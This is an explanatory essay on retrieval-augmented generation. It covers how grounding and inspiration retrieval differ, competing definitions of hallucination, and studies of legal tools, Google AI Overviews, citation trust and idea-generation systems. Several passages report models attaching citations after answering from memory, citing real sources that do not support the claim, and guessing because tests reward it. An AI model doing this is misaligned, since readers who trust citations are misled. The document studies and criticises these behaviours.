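# Retrieval for inspiration and retrieval for facts: what grounding a language model in sources constrains

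## How retrieval works and the two jobs it is given

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique in which software searches a collection for material relevant to a request and adds what it finds to a language model's input before the model starts writing. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the first systems to carry it. Most people encounter RAG in tools meant to keep answers close to a set of sources, such as a search assistant that links to web pages or a chatbot that draws on a company's manuals. The aim there is grounding, which means that the model's factual statements rest on the documents. Researchers and writers also give models papers, notes or stories in the hope of getting something new. Both uses rely on the same process, but they have different and sometimes opposite standards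 for a good result.

### One token at a time

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It uses the request, any instructions and whatever it has already written to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, usually at random but favoring likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" has nearly all the probability, "a" has some of the rest, and "Lyon" has very little. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, describe a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before it.

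Without retrieval, the model's knowledge of the world has to come from training. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts its training text well, and a good deal of factual knowledge ends up stored in them. A model's parametric memory is what it can state from its weights alone.

But a model can predict text well and still produce false statements. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A good predictor should assign a fairly high probability to sentences like this, since people often write them. If the model makes one up, with a name, a place and a day, the sentence is almost certainly false, but a reader can't tell that from the wording.

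### What retrieval changes

RAG changes the model's input but leaves this writing procedure alone. Lewis and colleagues built an index beforehand by splitting a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places passages on similar matters near one another, and the stored vectors formed the index. When a question arrives, another network turns it into a vector, and the system searches for the passages whose vectors match it best. It adds the text of the top few passages, called the retrieved context, to the question, and the model writes with both in its input. An older search method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It did better than vector search on a fact-checking task but much worse on open question answering.

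In a survey from October 2026, Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, list the same steps in the same order, so the outline has lasted, even though Lewis and colleagues ran it with a model of 400 million parameters, tiny by today's standards. They also print essentially the same formula:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), summed over the retrieved passages z

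Here x is the request, y is a possible output and z is one retrieved passage. The term p(z | x) is the weight the search gives a passage for this request. The weight is larger when the vectors match better, and the weights add up to one. The term p(y | x, z) is the probability that the model writes y given the request and that passage as input. The probability of the output is the product of these two terms, summed over the retrieved passages.

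Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the search returns two passages. The better one gets a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3. The model writes the right year with probability 0.9 when given the better passage and 0.2 when given the other. Its overall probability of writing the right year is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The remaining 0.31 covers everything else the model might write, including wrong years.

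Many systems now skip the sum, putting all the passages into one input and running the model once. The algorithm that Sunil and colleagues give alongside the formula also does this. It replaces the sum with a single term, the probability of y given x and all the passages together. What follows applies to both methods.

Nothing in the formula sets the probability of any output to zero. A retrieved passage can raise the probability of the right year from 1 per cent to 95 per cent and lower that of a wrong year to 0.01 per cent, but the model can still produce the wrong year. Kalai and Vempala point out that a model that gives every string a positive probability, as language models commonly do, will also produce falsehoods with positive probability, though rarely if that probability is small. It is therefore useful to ask how much retrieval changes these probabilities.

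Changing the passages a language model retrieves can change its answers a great deal. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one. With the 2016 Wikipedia as its index, the system named the 2016 leaders correctly 70 per cent of the time. With the 2018 index, it named 68 per cent of the 2018 leaders correctly. When the index and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12 per cent (2018 index, 2016 leaders) and 4 per cent (2016 index, 2018 leaders). The model's weights were the same in every test.

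Yet the system still drew on its parametric memory. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it answered 11.8 per cent of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A system that can only copy from passages would have scored zero. The team also had the model write a quiz clue about Hemingway and tracked which passage carried the most weight at each token. The relevant passage dominated at the start of each book title, then the weights flattened out, which suggests the model could finish the title without it. The same kind of model without retrieval completed *The Sun Also Rises* when given the words "The Sun".

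### Where a stricter limit can come from

The copying system sets a hard limit during decoding, the step at which software picks the tokens, by allowing only words from a passage. Ordinary systems often discard the least likely tokens at this step, but they do so without checking whether the passages support what remains, so they can keep a wrong name that the model gives a high probability. A checker can also impose a hard limit after the answer is written, by comparing it with the passages and removing whatever they do not support. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why errors against a given source must occur, because anyone who can verify such errors can filter them out. That holds only as far as the checker is reliable.

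Instructions and training are softer constraints because they affect the same probabilities that retrieval does. A prompt may tell the model to use only the passages and to reply "I don't know" if they don't contain the answer. In *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to models from 2024 under three instructions: use only the passages, use the passages first and memory second, or use memory first and the passages second. Some passages agreed with the model's memory, some contradicted it and some were irrelevant. The right answer therefore depended on the instruction as well as the facts. No model got more than half of the questions right under every combination of instruction and passage type.

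Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most of the popular tests they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model tuned to do well on such tests learns to guess. Retrieval does not remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better on average than admitting ignorance when the search turns up nothing decisive.

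### Two ways to succeed

Whether such a limit is desirable depends on the job. For factual work, *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources". The system has to supply a source passage P with its statement s, and the statement passes if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s".

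Their example is a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, in November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes, because a reader can work out his age from the two dates. "He was 25 years old" can't be judged on its own, because the reader needs the earlier conversation to know who "he" is and when he was 25. So annotators first decided, without seeing the source, whether they understood the output, and then whether the source supported all of it. An output fails if any detail is unsupported or the wording is misleading. Other evaluations are less strict. They split an answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately, and count how many pass.

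Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the accuracy and quality of the source to other measures. Their standard also doesn't establish that the source led the model to make the statement, a separate property called citation faithfulness. It can reward an informative answer only when the passages contain enough information to give one, a condition called sufficient context. Otherwise, the best output is to decline to answer.

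Inspiration retrieval, which fetches material to prompt a new idea or text, has different criteria. In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) require a creative scientific idea to be novel, meaning distant from what people already know, because otherwise it is redundant. It must also have value, meaning that it is correct, plausible, feasible or useful, or it is arbitrary. Retrieved papers help by supplying existing concepts for the model to recombine. A proposal that fully passes the "According to P" test fails this standard because it is already in P. The two standards still overlap in science, where a new hypothesis should not rest on a misreading of the papers behind it, but they overlap much less in fiction.

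Researchers who study hallucination have long recognized that some tasks allow more invention than others. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, write that open-ended generation, such as continuing a story, "requires the model to hallucinate text", whereas a summary has to stay with its document or at least with the facts. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, find very little tolerance for invention in summaries and more in open-ended conversation, where keeping the user engaged also matters. They also note that "hallucination" was first used in computer vision, in a more positive sense, for techniques that sharpen an image by filling in detail the camera did not capture.

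An invented passage shows how little has to change:

*Edith Marr kept the Carrow Point light from 1878 to 1909. She wrote down the weather every night.*

One person asks who kept the light in 1900. The system retrieves the passage, and the model answers, "Edith Marr, who took over the post from her father." The passage supports the name but doesn't mention her father, so the answer fails the test. Such posts did sometimes pass from parent to child, so the added detail is plausible and gives the reader no reason to check it.

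Another person supplies the same passage and asks for the opening of a story. The model writes, "Edith Marr took over the post from her father, and all that first winter she set out two cups." The father, who is not in the passage, is now the best part of the response. A story that kept strictly to the passage would only repeat its two sentences. In the formula, the passage z is the same and only the request x has changed. A novelist might want both kinds of behaviour at once, with the model free to invent the father but not to change the dates.

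### Supported claims and true claims

The claim about the father fails because it lacks support, and nobody had to check whether he existed. A claim is supported when a source's content is enough to establish it, and true when it matches the world. A claim can therefore be supported but false, or true but unsupported. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. For a more believable mistake, suppose that the document reads: "The most recent Summer Olympics took place in Madrid in 2024."

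| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The document supports it** | "There was a Summer Olympics in 2024." | "The 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Madrid." |
| **The document does not support it** | "The 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Paris." | "The 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town." |

The answer "Madrid" passes the test of Rashkin and colleagues, and "Paris" fails it. The test is working as intended, because it measures only whether the source supports an answer (the rows of the table), not whether the answer is true (the columns). A system can therefore get a perfect score for support while repeating a bad source.

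A true claim that no source supports is an awkward case. Maynez and colleagues found an example involving a BBC article about London's mayoral race. The article never gave the year of the election, but one model's summary correctly added "2016", as did a journalist's summary. The researchers argue that such additions are acceptable in a summary when they are true. In their sample of 500 articles, however, more than 70 per cent of the one-sentence summaries contained something that the article did not support, and over 90 per cent of the material brought in from outside the article was wrong.

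*Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (Stolfo, 2024) looked for support more widely, in both the retrieved passages and the models' training text. Even for Falcon 180B, the largest model in the study, about a quarter of the outputs that contained a correct answer had support in neither place. Some of that may come from gaps in the search or mistakes by the automatic checker. But many of the unsupported sentences had the right name in a claim that was false or made no sense, so matching the answer key did not make them true. All of these models are long out of date, and so are the percentages, but it is still hard to tell an addition that happens to be true from a false one without a source to check.

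Which of the claims in the table are "hallucinations"? Researchers disagree. For Maynez and colleagues it is the whole bottom row, Paris included. The widely used definition in the survey by Ji and colleagues, content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", picks out the same row. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues mean plausible falsehoods, which is the right-hand column: Madrid counts and Paris does not. (They make an exception for fiction that someone has asked for.)

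Bang and colleagues define hallucination by comparing the output with the input and the training data, not with facts about the world. They call the Paris answer factual but hallucinated. If a model whose training ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games, its answer is wrong but not hallucinated, because it matches what the model learned. Stolfo counts text as hallucinated only if neither the training data nor the retrieved passages support it. By that definition, the Paris answer is not a hallucination either, provided that the training data covered the 2024 Games. Cape Town is the only claim in the table that is a hallucination under all of these definitions.

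Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to reconcile the definitions by requiring researchers to specify, for each evaluation, what counts as the reference for truth and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. If a document places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, a researcher who works on summaries may call that a hallucination, while one who works on general questions may not. In the table above, Paris is the error if the document takes precedence over facts about the world, and Madrid is the error if those facts take precedence. They also allow the verdict "unknown" for claims that the reference cannot settle, and do not automatically count these as hallucinations. The claim about Edith Marr's father would be "unknown" if the passage were the only reference,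 although it fails the attribution test. If a developer reports that retrieval cut hallucinations by 40 per cent, the figure could describe false claims or unsupported ones, and one can fall without the other.

Researchers also disagree about whether confidence is part of the definition of hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error, rather than any wrong or uncertain output. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, and 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

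Some researchers prefer the word "confabulation", a clinical term for false stories that fill gaps in memory with no intent to deceive. Kim and colleagues reserve it for confident errors that persist however the question is rephrased, which they take as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge or cannot access it. In a broader sense, a confabulation is a fluent statement presented as fact without adequate basis, even if it turns out to be true. The father in the answer about the lighthouse fits this broader definition, but the father in the story does not, because he is not presented as fact.

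## Does retrieval prevent confabulation or hide it? The main views

Suppose the answer about Edith Marr's father had ended with a link to the lighthouse passage. The link would open a real page that confirmed Marr's name, and a hurried reader might well accept the claim about her father too. Retrieval would have supplied a name the model was unlikely to have in its weights, but it would also have made the invented detail easier to believe.

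People disagree about which of these effects matters more. Legal publishers and Google argue that retrieval constrains a model because it supplies the facts and gives readers a way to check them. Some academic critics argue that it can make a guess look like a sourced claim. Others see retrieved text as one more influence on the output and think any binding constraint has to come from elsewhere.

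### Retrieval as a constraint

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) criticize the legal research tools they tested in *Hallucination-Free?*, but they explain the appeal of retrieval well. They compare a model without retrieval to someone taking a closed-book exam. If asked when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the model has to rely on its training. That may be enough for a famous case, but the training data may contain little or nothing about an obscure one, and the model can still produce a plausible year. Retrieval makes the exam open-book by giving the model the record of the case.

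Legal research companies had good reason to advertise this, since a New York lawyer had recently faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Magesh and colleagues record that Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters later bought, spoke of "eliminating" hallucinations. In October 2023, LexisNexis launched a research assistant called Lexis+ AI, promising "hallucination-free linked legal citations". A month later, Thomson Reuters launched an assistant for Westlaw, its legal database. In Thomson Reuters' *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, the product director Erik Lindberg says that tools like ChatGPT often give answers that "sound plausible but are completely false". He says the company avoids this "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw" and by making further checks. The company adds that a model's training data stops at some date while the law keeps changing, and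 that footnotes let a lawyer read the passages behind an answer.

The promise about citations is narrower than it sounds, which makes it easier to defend. Software can test whether a link opens a real case in the company's database before a lawyer sees the answer. This puts a hard limit on the citation but not on what the answer says about the case. LexisNexis also runs every citation through Shepard's, its service for tracking how later courts have treated a case. In the same press release, LexisNexis promises only to minimize the risk of invented content, and in a later one for the UK market it speaks of "reducing the risk".

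Thomson Reuters' *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom*, written after two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors, recommends retrieval as a way to ensure that answers come only from validated material. It puts accuracy above 95 per cent for tools built on curated legal databases and at 60 to 70 per cent for public ones, but describes no test behind either figure. Court staff had used ChatGPT in one case and Perplexity in the other. Perplexity already retrieves and cites web pages, so the argument for retrieval must also depend on the quality of the collection searched.

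Google makes a similar case for the open web. Its AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. After some of them became notorious in May 2024, Google responded with *AI Overviews*, which says the summaries differ from chatbots because the model works with Google's ranking systems and shows only information "backed up by top web results". Google says they therefore "generally don't 'hallucinate'", and that errors usually occur because the system has misread the query or a page, or because the web has little good information on the subject.

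One notorious query was "How many rocks should I eat?" Almost nobody had asked Google this before, and few web pages discussed it seriously. The AI Overview linked to a satirical article on the subject that a geological software company had republished. According to Google, the model had invented nothing. Google therefore worked on source selection by limiting satire and forum posts, and it tried to stop summaries from appearing for nonsensical questions.

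Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) repeats the claim about AI Overviews but concedes that AI Mode, an experimental feature that answers a wider range of queries, may in rare cases confidently present something inaccurate. It also describes training that rewards the model for statements that are likely to be accurate and that its inputs support. Retrieval is therefore only part of the constraint, since training also makes the model more likely to use what the search finds.

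Retrieval can be useful without eliminating errors. Mike Dahn, who runs product management for Westlaw, replied to a draft of the study by Magesh and colleagues in a guest post for Thomson Reuters. The company had tested its assistant on hundreds of realistic questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior one settling disagreements. Dahn put accuracy at about 90 per cent. The company warns of inaccuracies on the product's homepage, and Dahn argues that lawyers can usually spot a wrong answer quickly by following its references. At that accuracy, a draft with its sources attached could still save a careful lawyer hours.

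### Retrieval as a disguise

Dahn's defence assumes that people follow the references and can do so quickly. Magesh and colleagues doubt that checking is quick. A lawyer can discover that a case is invented by searching for it. But to find out that a real case doesn't support the claim, the lawyer has to read and understand it, judge whether it still has authority and compare it with the answer. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than outright fabrication because they are subtler.

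Magesh and colleagues give the example of asking Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The assistant offered a real 2010 opinion by a different judge, with a real citation and a working link. They point out that if a working link were enough to make a tool "hallucination-free", a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would qualify. They call a correct answer "misgrounded" when it cites a source that doesn't support it, and count it as a hallucination.

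A citation can mislead even when the source supports the claim. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) imagine someone asking a medical system about drug interactions. The model produces the answer from its training and then cites a retrieved document that happens to agree. This is post-rationalisation, in which a model answers first and then attaches a citation that seems to fit. A reader would reasonably assume the answer came from the document.

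Van Dort and Heuss examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to see how it decides to cite when answering single-fact questions. The decision relied heavily on the shallow cue of whether the document and the question mentioned the same thing, such as Uganda. They suggest that this process can run alongside the one that produces the answer, and warn of an "illusion of verifiability". Amplifying the parts of the model involved in citing also raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1 to 2.4 per cent on 6,808 harder questions that draw on several documents. However, these results all come from one small model. We would also expect the document and the question to share a name when a model really is using the document, so the cue doesn't by itself show that a given citation is unfaithful.

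The other half of the argument is about readers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own through a website and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no citations, one or five. They found the links by running a web search after ChatGPT had written its answer, so none of the sources had contributed to the text. Some participants saw links found for their own question, and others saw links found for other people's questions.

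Trust averaged 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimated that a citation raised trust by 0.39 points and that making it random lowered trust by 0.27, so a random citation still raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with none. These effects are small on a ten-point scale. The analysis treats 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten of them, so the results are less certain than they look.

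Participants could see a link's address by hovering over it, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, about 10 per cent. Hovering is a much weaker check than reading the page, but it seems to have helped a little, since random citations that people checked did not increase trust compared with no citation. Ding and colleagues found no sign, however, that people who had checked a random link trusted the chatbot less afterwards.

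Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 people, chosen to represent US adults. Participants saw text from Google's AI Overviews for nine set queries, on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines. The presentation changed while the information stayed the same, so differences in trust could not come from better or worse answers. Participants rated each result on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and said whether they would share it with a friend.

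Adding references significantly increased both trust and willingness to share, and it made no difference whether the references were valid, broken or made up. Individually, only three of the nine queries showed a significant effect, those on inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI. The effect was not significant for vaccines or healthcare, where misplaced trust might do more harm.

Bad citations reduced trust somewhat in one experiment but not in the other. The reason may be that a link taken from another person's question looks out of place as soon as its address appears, whereas a made-up reference can look relevant. If so, the difference supports the critics' view, because the bad citations that retrieval systems produce are more likely to be on topic.

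Some results from the larger experiment don't support them, though. Li and Aral found that people who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw the AI answer without them, so some readers do check. Participants also trusted the same information less when told that AI had produced it. Reading Google's explanation that high-quality web results reduce hallucination had no average effect on trust or sharing, although it made people without a college degree more willing to share.

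### Retrieval as one more influence

In December 2023 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, objected in a post to the phrase "hallucination problem", writing that "in some sense, hallucination is all LLMs do. They are dream machines" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison). In his account, a prompt starts the dream and the model's hazy recollection of its training documents shapes it. The result is usually useful, and he argued that people call it a hallucination only when it is false.

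Karpathy treats language models and search engines as opposite extremes. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* quotes him as saying, "An LLM is 100% dreaming and has the hallucination problem". A search engine doesn't dream at all and has a "creativity problem", since it can only return what already exists. RAG combines the two. The search engine still only returns documents, and the language model that reads them is still dreaming in Karpathy's sense, but with better material to draw on.

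In the same post, Karpathy distinguishes the bare language model from the assistant that people use. He says that the assistant does have a hallucination problem and lists retrieval as perhaps the most common way to reduce it. His claim is that a model uses the same process to report a retrieved fact as to invent one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes the same point, stating that when the model doesn't have the answer, the most probable continuation is still fluent and confident. On this view, a retrieved passage is more text in the input, and how far the model treats it as evidence depends on the model's training and instructions.

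Thomson Reuters' *Why your legal AI needs more than the open web* appears to contradict this directly, saying that the company's assistant, CoCounsel, "doesn't just generate text by predicting the next word". The page then describes how CoCounsel plans the research, checks citation histories and weighs authorities. But a language model still predicts tokens when it carries out steps like these, and the added reliability comes from the order of the steps and the checks between them. Casetext had similarly argued on JD Supra that lawyers could not trust generative AI alone but could trust a product built around it. The providers and Karpathy disagree less on this point than their wording suggests.

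Kalai and colleagues think the missing constraint lies in how developers score models. They accept that retrieval reduces hallucinations, citing several studies, but their point that tests reward guessing applies to models with retrieval too. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer, however the model works and whatever is in its input.

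They propose to state a confidence target, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability of being right, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

Suppose a search for a bridge's opening date returns two pages that disagree, and the model's best answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Under ordinary scoring, answering earns 0.7 points on average and declining earns none, so the model should answer. With a confidence target of 90 per cent, a mistake loses 9 points, so answering earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points on average and the model should decline. The retrieved pages are the same in both cases, so the scoring alone determines whether the model should answer.

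Kalai and colleagues also mention errors that search may not fix, such as miscounting the letters in a word, where the question already contains all the information the model needs. But their argument is about what would maximize a score, and developers can train for other things. Google described training AI Mode with rewards for statements backed up by the inputs, which is an attempt to change the incentive directly.

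### Fewer errors, harder to spot

These views are largely compatible. According to LawNext's *Major Thomson Reuters News* (2023), Dahn said while launching the Westlaw assistant that hallucinations were not the main problem with AI legal research, because an answer can be free of them and still be inaccurate. The assistant's critics later made the same point. Magesh and colleagues found fewer hallucinations in the legal tools than in GPT-4 without retrieval, though still in 17 to 33 per cent of answers. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found that cited pages failed to support 11 per cent of the claims, and that this had little to do with the quality of the sources.

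Retrieval can make errors rarer without leaving readers better off, if readers miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Suppose a chatbot without retrieval gets 30 answers in 100 wrong, and a lawyer catches 20 of them because the cases don't exist. With retrieval, only 12 answers are wrong, but every citation now opens a real case, and the lawyer catches only 2. Errors have fallen by 60 per cent, yet 10 still reach the client because the share the lawyer misses has risen from a third to five-sixths. If that share had risen only to a half, 6 would have reached the client.

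Both trust experiments recorded how much people trusted an answer, but neither measured that share, and trusting a correct answer more isn't a mistake. The share surely also depends on the reader. A lawyer whose name is on the filing has more reason to open every case than a paid participant asking trivia questions has to open every source. So Dahn could be right about careful lawyers while the critics are right about most people who use a search engine.

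### Where the views part

Experiments can address most of the remaining disagreements. If models often ignore a clear and accurate document in their input, the claim that retrieval constrains them is weaker. If they reliably follow documents that contradict their training, and cite the ones they used, there is much less reason to worry that retrieval hides confabulation. Lewis and colleagues found some support for each side. Changing the index changed most of the answers in their leadership test, but the same system also answered some questions when no passage contained the answer.

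The idea that retrieval merely influences a model is harder to refute, because almost any result fits it. It is useful only with a prediction about what will strengthen or weaken the influence. The people quoted above did not make all of the predictions below, but the predictions follow fairly naturally from their arguments. The link is weakest for originality, because the providers and their critics are concerned with facts.

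| Question | If retrieval constrains | If retrieval disguises | If retrieval only influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does retrieved material make output more original? | It keeps output close to the sources, which is a drawback here | Borrowed ideas can pass as new when readers don't see the sources | It depends on what the search returns and what the prompt asks for |
| Do models answer from the text or from memory? | From the text, and they decline when it has no answer | Often from memory, even with a document present | From whichever makes an answer more probable, so wording and training matter |
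| Do citations show where a claim came from? | Usually, and readers can confirm it | Not reliably, even when the source supports the claim | Only if something besides retrieval ties the claim to the source |
| Do false statements become rarer in real use? | Yes, and most of the rest come from poor sources or misreadings | Perhaps, but those that remain look better supported | Yes where the search finds the answer, much less where it doesn't |
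| Can invention be held back when facts are wanted? | Yes, with a good collection and a good search | Only if someone compares each claim with its source | Only with outside checks, or with training and scoring that make guessing costly |

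## How retrieved work is used to seed new ideas

A source that is wrong, badly written or about another subject can still give someone a useful idea. A small experiment with human writers illustrates this.

In *Inspiration through Observation*, Roemmele (2021) gave 23 people sets of three words, such as "shoulders, waves, color", and asked them to write sentences that used the words in order and were "storiable", meaning that a reader would want to hear the rest of the story. Each person wrote two sentences for each of five sets. They then repeated the same sets while viewing five sentences from a small language model, and had to write something different from all of them. Sixteen readers then compared three sentences at a time, one written before the examples appeared, one written after and one by the model, and picked the one whose story they most wanted to read.

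The model was a version of GPT-2, and many of its sentences were odd, such as "He sat down in the woods he had used as a bath." Given the words "shoulders, waves, color," it described a man whose hair was cropped short but also flowed down his shoulders. The writer who saw this had first written about diving through waves with aching shoulders. Although the example made no sense, its mention of hair was enough to prompt the writer to describe a new haircut with waves of bright pink.

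The overall effect was tiny. In 1,744 judgments, readers chose the later sentences 36.5 per cent of the time, the earlier ones 35.6 per cent and the model's 27.9 per cent. The examples seem to have helped only with sets of words that rarely go together, where the writers' share rose from 32.9 to 37.5 per cent, a statistically significant gain. With easy sets it fell from 38.4 to 35.4 per cent, which could be chance. Everyone wrote without the examples first, so some of the gain may be due to practice. Roemmele did find some sign that the examples had an influence, since the later sentences were closer to them in meaning, but only by 0.923 to 0.921 on a scale that ends at 1.

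### Old papers as raw material

Inspiration retrieval gives the examples to a model instead of a person, and usually takes them from published research. The idea is older than language models. In 1986 Don Swanson proposed that if some papers connect A with B, and others connect B with C, then A and C may be connected too. Wang, Downey and colleagues (2023) object in *SCIMON* that a pair of terms isn't enough for a research idea because it leaves out the problem and its constraints. Their system, SciMON, takes a description of a problem and writes a sentence proposing how to address it.

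The description comes with a "seed term" to focus on. In the main example, the problem is that language models are costly to keep up to date, and the seed term is "knowledge acquisition". The system then searches one of three places for "inspirations", which are short phrases or titles.

| Where the system looks | What it takes | What it found in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers on similar problems | The key term in each paper's solution | "linked knowledge graph" |
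| A knowledge graph, which links methods to the tasks that earlier papers used them for | The terms next to the seed term | "image matching" and "collaborative web text annotation editor", among others |
| The reference list of the paper the problem came from | The titles most similar to that paper | "episodic memory in lifelong language learning" |

The reference list is a large hint, because the researchers who compiled it already had the idea the system is meant to produce. Wang and colleagues defend its use on the grounds that it stands in for reading a scientist would give the system.

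The system gives a language model the problem and the inspirations it has retrieved from papers, and the model builds on them to write an idea. The system then uses that idea as a search query to find the 20 most similar ideas in earlier papers. If any of them score above 0.6 for similarity, it shows them to the model with an instruction to propose something significantly different. This repeats until no earlier idea scores that high.

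Six volunteers with graduate training in the field rated ideas for 50 problems without knowing which version of the system had written them. An idea counted as helpful if it was relevant, clear, reasonable and different enough from the description of the problem. GPT-4 did best, and did slightly better without inspirations. The volunteers found 73 per cent of its ideas helpful when it had seen only a few sample problems and solutions, and 66 per cent when it also had terms from the knowledge graph. Terms from the graph made no difference to GPT-3.5's share of helpful ideas, and titles from the reference list cut it from 33 to 16 per cent. The share for T5, a much smaller model that Wang and colleagues trained for the task, rose from 22 to 48 per cent with terms from similar problems, although this version also had extra training to stop it copying phrases from the problem.

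The graph seemed to add substance to GPT-4's ideas. In direct comparisons, judges found more technical detail in the version with inspirations 48 per cent of the time and more novelty 45 per cent of the time, and most of the rest were ties. But both versions fell far short of the papers that the problems came from. Judges found the paper's own idea significantly more novel and more technical in 85 per cent of comparisons, and ambiguous or lacking context in the other 15 per cent.

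Judges found 56 per cent of the revised ideas more novel after one round of the revision loop, but the model often moved away from earlier work by adding fashionable components. Asked how to find the boundaries between units of speech, it first suggested a model that predicts pauses. Two rounds later this had become "Adaptive Speech Unit Boundary Detection", with attention mechanisms and reinforcement learning. The real paper's simpler solution was a module that accumulates sound step by step and detects the boundary as it goes. New terms lower the similarity score, so the loop can reward a model for adding unnecessary components as well as for improving the idea.

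A small follow-up in biochemistry was more encouraging. Two judges found 35 per cent of a medical model's ideas helpful when it received no inspirations, and 80 per cent when it received terms from similar problems. Wang and colleagues call this test preliminary.

SciMON searches using the problem or idea it already has, so it tends to find closely related work. *Nova* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tries to widen the search by having the model plan it. The system starts from a recent paper and writes 15 rough ideas. For each one, the model decides which fields might be useful, searches them, writes ten new ideas from what it finds and keeps three. After three rounds it has 405 ideas, which it groups into 100.

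Hu and colleagues tested which parts of their system, Nova, mattered by removing planning and retrieval in turn and counting the ideas that were both novel and distinct from one another. Without either, the count levelled off at about 31. With retrieval alone, it reached 42 in the second round and ended at 44. They report that the full system produced 3.4 times as many as the version without planned searching. Software counted the ideas, treating one as novel if it found nothing similar among the ten most relevant papers. Ten human experts also compared Nova with three other systems, and 37.5 per cent of the ideas they put in their top four were Nova's, compared with the 25 per cent expected from an even split.

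### Discovery in three steps

When a system like SciMON produces a weak idea, it is hard to tell whether it found the wrong papers or made poor use of the right ones. *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates these problems by dividing discovery into finding inspirations, combining them with the research question to form a hypothesis, and ranking the resulting hypotheses.

Their example is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. The background is multi-layer logistic regression, in which layers of simple units each feed into the next. The problem is working out how much a unit near the start contributed to an error at the end. The inspiration is the chain rule from calculus, which gives the rate of change of nested functions by multiplying the rates at each step. Applying it backwards through the layers, from the error to the first unit, gives backpropagation.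 The chain rule is standard in calculus textbooks, but someone searching for work on multi-layer regression would have had no reason to come across it.

Liu and colleagues write the first two steps as a formula:

P(h | b) ≈ Π P(iⱼ | b, hⱼ₋₁, I) × P(hⱼ | b, hⱼ₋₁, iⱼ), multiplied over the inspirations j = 1 to k

Here b is the background, I is the literature, iⱼ is the inspiration added at step j, and hⱼ is the hypothesis after that step. The first factor is the probability of finding the right inspiration and the second is the probability of combining it correctly with what is already there.

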